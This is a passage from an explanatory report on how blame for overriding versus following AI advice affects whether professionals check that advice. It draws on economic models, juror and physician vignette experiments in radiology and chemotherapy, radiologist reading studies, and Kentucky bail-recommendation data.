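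Reducing the blame for mistakes made by following the AI has much the same effect as increasing the blame for mistaken overrides. A hospital may excuse mistakes made with the AI out of kindness to its staff, but in this example that stops them from checking, just as doubling the blame for mistaken overrides would.

Making the check effortless would not help in either case. Out of 1,000 cases, the check raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so after an alarm the AI is wrong with probability 0.64. The expected penalty is then 36b for overriding and 64a for following. When a is 0.5 and b is 1, overriding carries an expected penalty of 36 and following 32. When a is 1 and b is 2, the figures are 72 and 64. Both users would therefore follow the AI even after finding good evidence that it was wrong. Requiring them to open the images and spend a minute on each scan would take up their time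 without changing any decision, unless it also changed what they expected to be blamed for.

As the penalty for overriding rises, people stop checking before they stop acting on checks they have already made. With a fixed at 1, the user stops checking when b passes about 1.33, but a user who has already seen the alarm keeps overriding until b passes about 1.78. If b is 1.5, a radiologist who happened to notice that a scan was clear would report it as clear, but would not make the effort to find out. A study in which people are given the contrary evidence and asked what they would do could therefore miss the drop in checking.

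Equal treatment is not enough on its own either. If a and b are equal, the user checks only when they bear more than about 57% of the harm. Immunity for everyone removes the deviation penalty but also the reason to check, apart from the user's conscience. Heavier liability can encourage checking if it applies to both kinds of mistake. Checking has a larger advantage when a and b are both 2 than when they are both 1. The shares are assumed here, while in models of shared liability they are derived from rules for dividing damages between the user and the developer.

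### Why a better AI is harder to supervise

These results depend on how often the AI is wrong. If users bear the full harm whether they wrongly follow the AI or wrongly override it, checking is worthwhile for them only if the AI's error rate is above about 8%. Doubling the blame for mistaken overrides raises that threshold to about 13%. So when the AI errs between about 8% and 13% of the time, the heavier penalty leads users to follow it without checking, even though its suggestions are still worth checking.

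When the AI errs in fewer than 8% of cases, skipping this particular check is the right decision for everybody. At an error rate of 1%, about 14% of the check's alarms are correct, so a user who overrode the AI after every alarm would cause far more errors than they prevented. The organisation would then need a more accurate check, because pressing staff to use the existing one would make things worse.

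*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the worker decides how long to look. If an error takes κ minutes on average to find, R minutes to fix and c minutes to deal with later, checking is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above κ / (c − R). For an error that takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to clean up later, the threshold is about 0.85%.

Lijo counts all 600 minutes of clean-up against the worker, although somebody else often bears them. A worker who bears only 60 of those minutes has a threshold of 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%. Lijo's formula for the best checking time is κ × ln(error rate / threshold). If the AI has a 10% error rate, a worker who bears all 600 minutes would check its output for about 12 minutes, while one who bears 60 would not check it at all. Lijo's worker faces no penalty for correcting the AI, so this difference comes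 entirely from the discount for following.

In the same model, until the AI's error rate falls below the threshold, a worker who knows the AI's accuracy responds to a better tool by checking less. The organisation gets work faster, but the share that goes out with an error stays at 0.85%.

Underestimating the AI's error rate also reduces checking. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking drafts against company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when told the correct rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when told the correct rate. A human reviewer may react differently.

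A related problem arises when organisations reward good results, because checking adds less accuracy as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a worker who can submit the AI's output untouched or check it for mistakes. If the AI errs in 10% of cases and a worker who checks catches 80% of the errors, checking raises accuracy by 8 percentage points. If the AI errs in 1%, the same checking raises accuracy by 0.8 points. An employer who pays only for accuracy would have to pay ten times as much per point to make checking equally worthwhile. Bastani and Cachon identified this problem in 2025, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers base their effort on how capable they believe the AI is, and that belief may be wrong.

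Liability for bad outcomes has the same weakness. A radiologist who accepted every result from the best Stockholm tool without looking at the images would have been right about 69 times out of 70. Liability could deter this only through the one remaining case, and that patient may never find out that nobody checked the images.

### Paying people to think for themselves

If people gain too little from checking AI suggestions, one option is to pay them to check. Holstein and colleagues tried this with 180 people who had to identify objects in distorted pictures. An AI suggested an answer with a confidence level, and participants could accept the suggestion or classify the picture themselves. They had five minutes for 30 pictures, so classifying one themselves left less time for the rest.

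In the ordinary version, participants earned 6 pence for each correct answer and accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the picture themselves in about half of cases. A second group earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 pence if they had worked it out themselves. They accepted the suggestion without trying the picture in only 13% of cases, but their accuracy was slightly lower, at 63.2% compared with 64.3%. Many of them had found an easy way to collect the bonus, which was to choose to solve the picture themselves and then submit the AI's answer. This happened in 45% of cases, compared with 17% in the ordinary version. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they chose to solve pictures for the bonus even when they thought the AI was right.

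A third group could earn a larger bonus only for pictures where the AI had low confidence. Overall accuracy rose to 65.3%, and accuracy on the pictures that people usually judged better than the AI rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. However, participants found the work harder and got through fewer pictures.

The bonus for every picture made people look independent without improving their decisions. A hospital that rewarded radiologists for opening every scan would risk the same result. The targeted bonus works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and someone learns the right answer soon enough to pay the bonus. Both conditions are easy to meet with pictures of everyday objects, but in medicine it may take months to find out that a radiologist was wrong.

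### Withholding the suggestion

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the AI stay silent when its advice is likely to distort the decision more than it helps, since users can't wrongly override a recommendation they never received. Their preferred algorithm gives a recommendation only when following it is very likely to produce a better decision than the user would have made alone. If silence carries no penalty of its own, a designer who has that option can always find a policy that does at least as well as either the user or the AI alone, however large the penalty for overriding.

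In the example with H and M, suppose the AI recommends the safe action when M is in the top third, the risky action when M is in the bottom third, and nothing in between. With the penalty of 2 still in place, the pair errs in 9% of all cases, compared with 14% when the AI always gives a recommendation. Most of this improvement would occur even without a penalty, because the user can infer from the AI's silence that M is in the middle third. The silence also reduces the extra errors caused by the penalty from 1.6 percentage points to 0.7.

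Another option is to have the tool give a recommendation less often if users follow it too readily. If radiologists can't risk ignoring a flag, the hospital can set the tool to flag fewer doubtful scans. If users already see a probability, adding a label such as "high risk" gives them no new information, but they can be blamed for ignoring it. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that it is better to leave the label out.

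McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, tested different kinds of advice on 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Participants knew which role each of 25 applicants wanted, the algorithm had the applicant's personality type, and the two together determined whether the applicant was good. Using either piece of information alone would get 76% of decisions right. Participants got 69.5% right without advice, 76.2% with an algorithm that always gave its best prediction as a recommendation, and 78.8% with one that gave no recommendation for some personality types.

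The best result, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that always gave advice. Participants already knew that every engineering applicant was good, so the designers ignored engineers and based the advice on the applicants people were unsure about. Participants overrode this algorithm more often than the one that gave its best guess, in 26% of cases instead of 20%, and made better decisions. The experiment is only indirect evidence about blame, though, because a correct decision could earn a bonus but a mistaken override carried no extra penalty.

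Silence may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision, and stayed silent on a random selection of decisions for the other. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when the AI was sometimes silent, while others tended to accept less. The researchers' explanation is that confident users tire of reconciling the AI's opinion with their own, and silence gives them a rest.

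The advice in that experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement, but that might not be true with a fallible AI. If an AI makes suggestions only when its confidence is high, those suggestions will be right more often, which gives the user less reason to check them. This could be a worthwhile tradeoff for a hospital, since radiologists would spend their effort on the scans where the AI's confidence was low. The hospital would still need another way to catch the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

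Hiding a risk score that the software has calculated from the radiologist also creates a legal risk for the hospital. If a patient sues, their lawyer may ask to see the score, and the hospital would then have to explain why it kept a warning from the person making the decision.

### Penalties that vary and users who learn

In the models, the penalty is a known amount, but a radiologist deciding whether to dismiss a flag can only guess at it. It may depend on how serious the injury was, how confident the AI was and whether the radiologist wrote down a good reason. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a version in which the penalty grows with the AI's risk score, and users still follow the AI too often. But a penalty that shrinks when the user can show a careful check would work differently from a fixed Δ, because checking would then protect the user as well as the patient.

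The users in the 2022 model also know how the AI chooses its recommendations and combine that knowledge correctly with their own evidence. Someone with automation bias would follow the AI too often even without a penalty, and a penalty would make this worse. Someone who distrusts the AI more than it deserves might make better decisions with a modest penalty than without one.

The model also leaves out learning. Over months of use, a radiologist may discover which flags are usually false and earn a reputation for good overrides, which would make disagreement safer. A radiologist who stops looking would lose practice, and after a few years might do better by following the AI. The example with H and M also assumes that the user and the AI have independent information. A radiologist and an AI reading the same images will tend to miss the same faint bleeds, so a second reading adds less than it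 does in the example.

McLaughlin and Spiess cite field evidence that algorithmic recommendations change how much risk judges accept in bail decisions. This fits their model but does not show that fear of blame is the reason. The values of a and b in the checking calculation are also assumptions. In a malpractice case, whether b exceeds a depends on how jurors and medical experts judge a doctor who disagreed with the machine and was wrong.

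## How do jurors and medical experts judge people who override an AI?

In most experiments, people judge a professional more harshly for a mistake made by overriding an AI's advice than for the same mistake made by following it. The difference ranges from barely measurable to large enough that a professional with even odds in court would probably lose, and it can shrink when people learn how often the AI is wrong. Almost all of the evidence comes from short written cases, since few real lawsuits over AI advice have reached judgment.

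### The same dose, with and against the AI

Tobia and colleagues ran the earliest of the medical experiments in March 2020, using Price, Gerke and Cohen's chemotherapy case. The AI recommends either the standard dose or a much higher one, and the doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. About 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

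The researchers compared the ratings with four models of how people might judge the doctor:

- Follow the AI: the doctor is safer after taking the advice, whatever it was.
- Follow standard care: the doctor is safer after giving the standard dose, whatever the AI recommended.
- Follow both: each of these counts in the doctor's favour, so the safest choice is a standard dose that the AI also recommended.
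- Discretion: neither matters much, and people defer to the doctor.

The third model fitted best. Doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose received the highest average rating, 5.77, and those who rejected that advice received the lowest, 3.87. These two groups also gave different doses, so isolating the penalty for rejecting the AI's advice requires comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had recommended the high dose. For doctors who gave the high dose, the figures were 5.09 and 3.87. Going against the AI therefore lowered a doctor's rating by 1.22 points at either dose, nearly twice the 0.68-point drop for giving the high dose instead of the standard one.

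Tobia and colleagues found no sign that this average combined two groups, one that cared only about the AI and one that cared only about standard care. Ratings clustered around a single peak in every version, and 77% of participants gave both factors at least middling importance.

A weakness of the experiment is that the researchers dropped about a third of the people who finished it, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Random assignment should have produced groups of similar size, but 761 of the remaining participants had read about a doctor who followed the AI and only 595 about one who rejected it, possibly because the stories about rejection were harder to follow. The results held when the researchers included the people they had dropped.

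Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults, and in 2023 and 2024 with 248 German physicians. They asked members of the public to imagine being jurors and physicians to imagine being the medical expert in the case. They told everyone to assume that the treatment had caused the harm, so participants had to judge only whether other careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

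| Who rated the doctor | Dose given | AI recommended that dose | AI recommended the other dose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| US public, 2020 | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US public, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| US public, 2023 | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| German public | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |
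| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint on a scale that stops at 7.)

The American pattern is the same as in 2020, with an identical penalty for both doses, but the penalty is only a third as large. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one judging the doctor who followed the AI would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with about 70% in 2020. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as the tools became common. This result suggests the opposite, but two surveys with different screening questions can't establish a trend.

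Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors keep their discretion when the AI recommends nonstandard care, because US participants rated accepting and rejecting that advice about equally, at 5.16 and 5.03. The comparison by dose suggests that the ratings are close because two effects roughly cancel out. A doctor who rejects the high dose loses 0.42 points for contradicting the AI and gains 0.29 for giving standard care, so the AI's advice offsets the protection that standard care would otherwise provide. The researchers' test for equal ratings was also lenient. It treated any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalent, and here that is about 0.8 points, almost twice the penalty for contradicting the AI.

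### German doctors and the German public

The German results look less uniform. Physicians barely penalized a colleague who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice, but rated the colleague three quarters of a point lower when the dose was nonstandard. The German public showed the opposite pattern. When the penalties are tested separately, only the larger one in each group is statistically significant.

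The average penalty across the two doses is safer to rely on than the difference between them. It is about half a point among the physicians and a fifth of a point among the German public, and both averages are statistically significant. The paper's tests show that the difference between doses could be due to chance. If physicians applied the same penalty to both doses, a gap as wide as the one between 0.24 and 0.76 would still appear in about a quarter of samples this size. For the German public, the figure is about one in eleven. The difference is therefore weak support for a theory such as that doctors forgive a colleague who sticks to the textbook.

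The physicians' ratings matter most for German courts, which rely heavily on an independent medical expert. Physicians were more lenient than US laypeople, rating the doctor about two thirds of a point higher on average, and even their harshest average rating was well above the midpoint of the scale. But they were no less inclined than US laypeople to hold a disagreement with the AI against the doctor.

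Tacconelli and colleagues say that the physicians, too, judged the doctor by both the AI's advice and standard care. The evidence that standard care mattered is weak, because the dose did not significantly affect the physicians' ratings. The results fit a simpler explanation, that physicians care mainly about whether the doctor followed the AI. The experiment had only about 60 physicians per version, too few to settle which explanation is right. The physicians worked at four university hospitals, and many may have had less specialist or courtroom experience than the experts German judges appoint.

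### A missed bleed that the AI had flagged

Unlike choosing a dose, which is a treatment decision, reading a scan is partly a matter of seeing what is there, so a missed abnormality may look worse if software found it. Michael Bernstein's group tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. 652 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 judged one who missed cancer in a patient's chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes five versions of each case. One didn't mention AI, and the other four varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rates.

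| Brain-bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged it, and participants knew that half its flags are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row. Without error rates, the deviation penalty is about 23 percentage points (72.9% minus 50.0%).

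Most of that gap comes from the harm done by disagreement. Compared with having no AI, contradicting a correct flag hurt the radiologist by 16.6 points, while the AI's agreement helped by only 6.3. With roughly 130 people per version, a 6.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The AI's agreement is therefore at best a modest defence, while its disagreement gives the patient's lawyer a strong argument. A hospital that buys such a tool could leave its radiologists more exposed to liability, even if the tool helps them find more bleeds.

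Hindsight may explain part of the penalty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote about radiologists and malpractice, on how hard it is to defend a miss once somebody has pointed out the abnormality and the jurors can see it. A radiologist can normally answer that the abnormality only looks obvious now. An AI flag undermines that answer, because the software found the bleed at the time, without knowing what would happen to the patient. For the same reason, it should help the radiologist if the AI also missed the bleed, since that suggests the bleed was hard to see. Perhaps jurors who already know where the bleed was find this less persuasive. The experiment did not test either explanation.

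Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as "magic". Someone who believes the software is nearly always right will struggle to see why a careful radiologist would contradict it.

### What error rates do to the verdict

If inflated expectations are the problem, telling people how often the AI is wrong should help. In the brain-bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false. That was slightly lower than the share when the AI had also missed the bleed.

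Error rates don't remove the penalty for contradicting the AI. A radiologist who missed the bleed along with the AI can also tell the jury how often the software is wrong, and when participants heard this, only about a third sided with the patient. When the radiologist had contradicted the AI, and participants also heard an error rate, the share siding with the patient was about 15 percentage points higher. The comparison is rough because the two groups heard different kinds of error rate, but each group heard the kind that its radiologist would want to show a jury.

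In the cancer case, error rates made no statistically significant difference. Nobody has explained why the results differed between the two cases, so a radiologist can't count on a table of error rates to persuade a jury.

The participants' leniency in the brain-bleed case is also hard to justify by the rate of false flags alone. If half the flags are false, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a brain bleed, which is an excellent reason to look again. The rate helps the radiologist's defence only if the radiologist read the scan carefully, because it shows how much weight the flag deserved against what the radiologist saw. The defence can be stronger with real tools, since nearly four in five flags were false in the national teleradiology program.

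Earlier experiments on auditors suggested that a tool's reliability affects how jurors assign blame. Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and their firms have long given them decision aids that suggest what to conclude from the figures. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave actual jurors a hypothetical lawsuit over a failed audit. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who had overridden it more responsible than one who had not used an aid. They placed less blame on an auditor who had followed the reliable aid's mistaken recommendation. When the aid was unreliable, whether and how the auditor used it made almost no difference to their judgments.

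Those jurors penalized people for ignoring good advice, which is more defensible than penalizing them for ignoring any advice. But the penalty still gives users a reason to follow a reliable aid even when it is wrong.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Bernstein's group next asked whether it matters how the radiologist worked. Their study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and an earlier version, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports the results. The case is the same missed brain bleed. The patient's scan was meant to rule out bleeding before treatment with t-PA, a drug that can worsen a bleed.

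The 282 participants first read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Then 142 of them read about a radiologist who looked at the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible, and 106 (74.7%) found a breach of duty. The other 140 read about a radiologist who interpreted the scan alone and then again with the AI's result, and 74 (52.9%) found a breach.

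The result for a single reading is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, which makes both more credible. The result for two readings is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient when there was no AI. An independent first reading seems to remove about as much blame as the flag added, although this compares people from separate experiments.

However, the radiologist whom jurors blamed less both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences influenced the jurors. Testing a third version, in which the radiologist looked twice but only after seeing the AI's flag, would separate the two explanations. If the second look matters, hospitals could ask for one only when the radiologist and the AI disagree. But if jurors want an independent opinion, radiologists would have to read every scan before seeing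 the AI's opinion, including the many on which they and the AI agree.

In an interview for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice has to settle for itself. The radiologist in the experiment missed the bleed both times, so the experiment doesn't show that two readings would have helped the patient. Jurors still gave credit for the process. A rule that encourages checking would need to give some credit of this kind, but a radiologist could also get it by recording a hasty first impression. Nobody knows whether an independent first reading also helps the defence when the AI misses the abnormality too.

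### Judges assessing auditors, and the public assessing a judge

Legal training doesn't seem to remove the penalty. By the early 1990s, some auditing firms had adopted decision aids partly so that staff would follow a standard the firm could defend in court. In *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993) presented 82 US judges with a claim against auditors and found that the judges relied on the firm's internal guidance. A firm's own standard can therefore become evidence against an employee who departs from it.

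Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995), in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, expected judges to be harder on an auditor who had not fully used an aid than on one who had no aid, and easier on an auditor who had used it fully. Only the first prediction held. Judges were no easier on an auditor who used the aid as intended and still missed the error.

This is the same asymmetry as in the brain-bleed case. Bernstein's samples are too small to establish it on their own, but it is harder to dismiss because professional judges showed it three decades earlier. The two situations aren't identical, because an auditor may fail to use an aid fully without disagreeing with it. The asymmetry is also not universal, since Lowe and colleagues' jurors rewarded auditors for following a reliable aid.

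The strongest evidence against a general deviation penalty comes from criminal justice. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a judge who puts a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then kills a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions the judge followed an algorithm that recommended probation, and in others the judge overrode one that recommended jail.

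Across the first two samples, totalling 2,765 people, participants blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm was involved than when the judge decided alone. Blame rose by 9% of the scale when the judge agreed with the algorithm and by about 6% when the judge disagreed, a difference that was not significant. In a third sample of 1,423 people, neither increase was significant. Participants also blamed the judge about as much for ignoring a probation officer as for ignoring the algorithm. The radiology experiments had no version in which a human colleague spotted the bleed, so the penalty they found might apply to ignoring any warning, whether from a person or an AI.

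Some participants seem to have blamed the judge for agreeing with the algorithm because they saw it as giving up part of the job. Others blamed the judge for disagreeing. Among participants shown a judge who had rejected the advice, those who trusted experts most assigned about a third more blame than those who trusted them least. The two reactions may partly offset each other in the average blame.

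The difference from medicine could come from the kind of mistake. A radiologist who misses a bleed has overlooked something that was on the scan. The judge could only predict what the driver would do, and many people think weighing such risks is a judge's job. The questions differed too. Ozer and colleagues asked how much blame the judge deserved, while Bernstein's group asked whether the radiologist had met a legal duty. Only an experiment that puts both cases and both questions to the same people could show which difference matters.

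### Blame for the doctor, whichever mistake it was

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* Viewpoint that doctors already carry too much of the responsibility for medical AI. They point out that hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors but leave them to work out when it is wrong. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as the most liable party, ahead of healthcare organisations, AI vendors and regulators.

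The Viewpoint is an argument and contains no new experiment. Its concern is different from the deviation penalty. A doctor could get the most blame after every error and still face no deviation penalty. In the calculation with the shares *a* and *b*, heavy blame for both kinds of mistake encouraged checking.

But that calculation assumes that a doctor who checks can usually tell good advice from bad. Patil doubts this. In McCombs School of Business' *Who’s to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), she says doctors have to interpret perfectly a technology that its own creators can't fully explain, and she expects them to hesitate as a result. The Viewpoint also predicts burnout and possibly more errors. If checking gives the doctor little information, raising the blame for both mistakes mainly makes the job more frightening. The three authors want hospitals to track which AI advice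 proved useful, share that information with doctors, and train them on simulated cases.

Patil also told Jayson in *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI* that people assign blame only after the fact. In the experiments on overriding, participants likewise always knew that the decision had ended badly.

### From a written case to a verdict

Real jurors would see the scan, hear the radiologist testify and listen to experts from both sides. Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors might generally defer to the expert who favours the AI. If so, a trial would increase the penalty. But a good defence expert could reduce it, as information about error rates did in the brain-bleed case.

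Jurors also have to reach a verdict together, and none of the medical experiments included deliberation, which could make a moderate difference between individuals much larger. Suppose that twelve people drawn at random from Bernstein's brain-bleed participants adopted the view that most of them started with. Where the AI had flagged the bleed, about 92% of such juries would begin with a majority for the patient. Where the AI had also missed the bleed, about 39% would, and another 23% would be evenly split. The 23-point difference among individuals would become a gap of more than 50 points among juries. In actual deliberation, a persuasive minority or a closer look at the evidence could narrow that gap.

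Every medical experiment also included harm to the patient, as a malpractice claim requires, so the experiments measured only the legal risk once harm has occurred. A doctor choosing between two treatments also has to consider how likely each is to end in harm. Suppose the chance of losing in court is 50% after harm from following the AI and 73% after harm from overriding it. Overriding still carries the lower legal risk if it makes harm at least a third less likely. A doctor who has already found strong evidence that the AI is wrong therefore has little to fear from a penalty of this size.

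The imaging experiments also cover only cases where the radiologist missed something that was there. None compared a radiologist who reports a bleed in a healthy patient after the AI flagged the scan with one who does so after the AI found nothing. Ozer and colleagues likewise studied only a judge who was too lenient. The experiments therefore don't show whether the penalty for unnecessary caution is smaller, as McLaughlin and Spiess expect.

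## Does fear of blame change how people use AI in practice?

A radiologist who expects jurors to judge a mistaken override harshly could study the scan more carefully before disagreeing with the AI, or could simply accept its answer. A study would need to vary the blame for overriding, keep the AI's advice the same, and count how many of the AI's errors people catch to find out which happens. No study has done all of this, but one experiment on radiologists comes fairly close.

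### Disagreements that stay on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Each time, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. In the first session the radiologists worked without AI. In the other three they saw supposed AI results that one of the researchers had chosen. Twelve results were wrong, with eight clear X-rays labelled "abnormal" and four cancers labelled "normal".

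Before one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file. Before another, they said they would delete the results. The AI's results were the same in both sessions. In the last session, the results again stayed on file, and a box marked the suspicious area on every X-ray that the AI classified as abnormal. The researchers analysed data from five of the six radiologists because the sixth had doubts about the cover story. The table covers only the X-rays on which the AI was wrong.

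| Session | Needless follow-up when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality | Missed cancer when the AI wrongly reported a normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept, with boxes | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Keeping the AI's results on file made radiologists 5.5 points more likely to go along with a false alarm, a statistically significant difference. The 6.3-point difference in missed cancers could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with the AI looks safer for liability purposes when its opinion is on record. The study is the most direct evidence available, since the advice was the same in both sessions and the researchers knew when it was wrong. It suggests that people follow the AI more when their disagreements with it are recorded.

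The record's effect is small compared with the harm done by the wrong advice. Even when the radiologists expected the results to disappear, a false alarm raised needless follow-ups by 29 points and a false all-clear raised missed cancers by 24 points. The record accounts for roughly a sixth of the total increase in needless follow-ups and a fifth of the increase in missed cancers. The rest presumably comes from automation bias or something like it, and would remain even if nobody could sue.

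The sample is also small. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions per session, so 5.5 percentage points is about two decisions. On the other hand, the effect could be larger in practice, because the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient could sue them. A real lawsuit might frighten people more than having their results kept on file. The radiologists gave only a recommendation and a confidence rating for each X-ray, so we can't tell whether they looked less carefully when the results stayed on file, or saw that the AI was wrong and agreed anyway.

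Drawing boxes reduced missed cancers by 12 points, about twice as much as deleting the results did, even though X-rays that the AI called normal had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the flagged X-rays, which left them more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. If the finding holds up, a hospital could prevent more misses by drawing boxes than by deleting the AI's results, and it could keep evidence that an injured patient might need.

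### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky were deciding real cases and had reputations to protect. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, the state has used algorithms since 1976 to assess defendants before trial. The version it introduced in March 2011 was a simple checklist that added points for things like a previous failure to appear in court. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

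Within a day of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail. In June 2011 a new state law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

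*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the information in the score. Judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, so the recommendation gave them no new information about a defendant. In about 131,000 cases, release without money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. If algorithms influenced judges only by informing them, the law should have had no effect.

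The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright therefore compared defendants who scored 13, just inside the moderate band, with those who scored 14 and counted as high risk. Before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to release the lower scorers without requiring money. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase combines the effect of the recommendation with any effect of judges newly hearing the risk level.

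To separate these, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in release rates there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. Dividing one by the other suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. If *w* is that share, *L* the effect of the label and *R* the effect of the recommendation, then

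R = 6.2 − (1 − w) × L.

The gap before the law was 6.5 points, so *L* can be at most about 8.1 points when *w* is 0.8. The recommendation alone therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Among defendants with a score of 14, judges released 16% without money bail, so the recommendation raised that rate by 30–40% for defendants near the boundary.

The 80% figure is the weakest part of this argument because the change from 7.9 to 9.9 points is not statistically significant. If judges had used the risk level in only half of cases, *L* could be as large as 13 points and the recommendation might have had no effect. Albright's other check depends less on this figure. Some defendants faced minor charges and had no risk factors, so any judge could see that they were low risk without hearing the label. Release without money also rose by about 15 points in this group, from 66%. Together, the two checks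 make a good case that the recommendation itself changed decisions.

### Why the recommendation worked

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made errors less damaging for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation to release can share the blame with the legislature that made it. Albright cites reports that New York judges routinely said the law had forced them to release people. Departing from a recommendation can also increase blame. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

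These examples make the explanation plausible, but the court data contain no measure of blame. Albright's test rules out the theory that recommendations work only by giving judges information about risk, but several other explanations remain. Judges may have felt they should do what the legislature asked. Having to give a reason may also have discouraged some overrides. A few words were enough, but the whole call lasted only minutes. A shorter abstract by Albright refers more cautiously to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" and does not mention liability.

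Kentucky also tests only half of the deviation penalty, the protection for people who follow a recommendation. A judge who rejected the advice and demanded money ran little risk of public blame, because the error would be invisible. Even after the increase, judges demanded money from roughly half of low- and moderate-risk defendants or kept them in jail. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts this pattern, in which people find it easier to override an algorithm's reassurance than its warnings.

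Albright did not measure how carefully judges considered each case or whether the new decisions were right, so these results don't show that judges checked less. The legislature wanted more releases, and some of the extra ones may have been better decisions than those they replaced. Albright calculates that a threshold of 4 points would have matched judges' existing habits, so the state was asking for a large change when it chose 14.

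Other accounts of the same reform differ on how much it achieved. The Intercept (2020) reported a 13-point rise in release without bail in the months after risk assessment became mandatory. A study of Kentucky and Virginia published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found little or no effect on incarceration, and wide variation in how closely judges followed the tools. Both findings can be true, because some defendants released without bail might otherwise have paid it and gone home. A recommendation can therefore change what judges order without changing the jail population much.

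Albright discusses three other studies that bear on whether officials follow recommendations for reasons other than their content:

- Hausman found that US immigration officials released half as many people after their system stopped recommending release. The system's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the effect of the recommendation alone is unclear.
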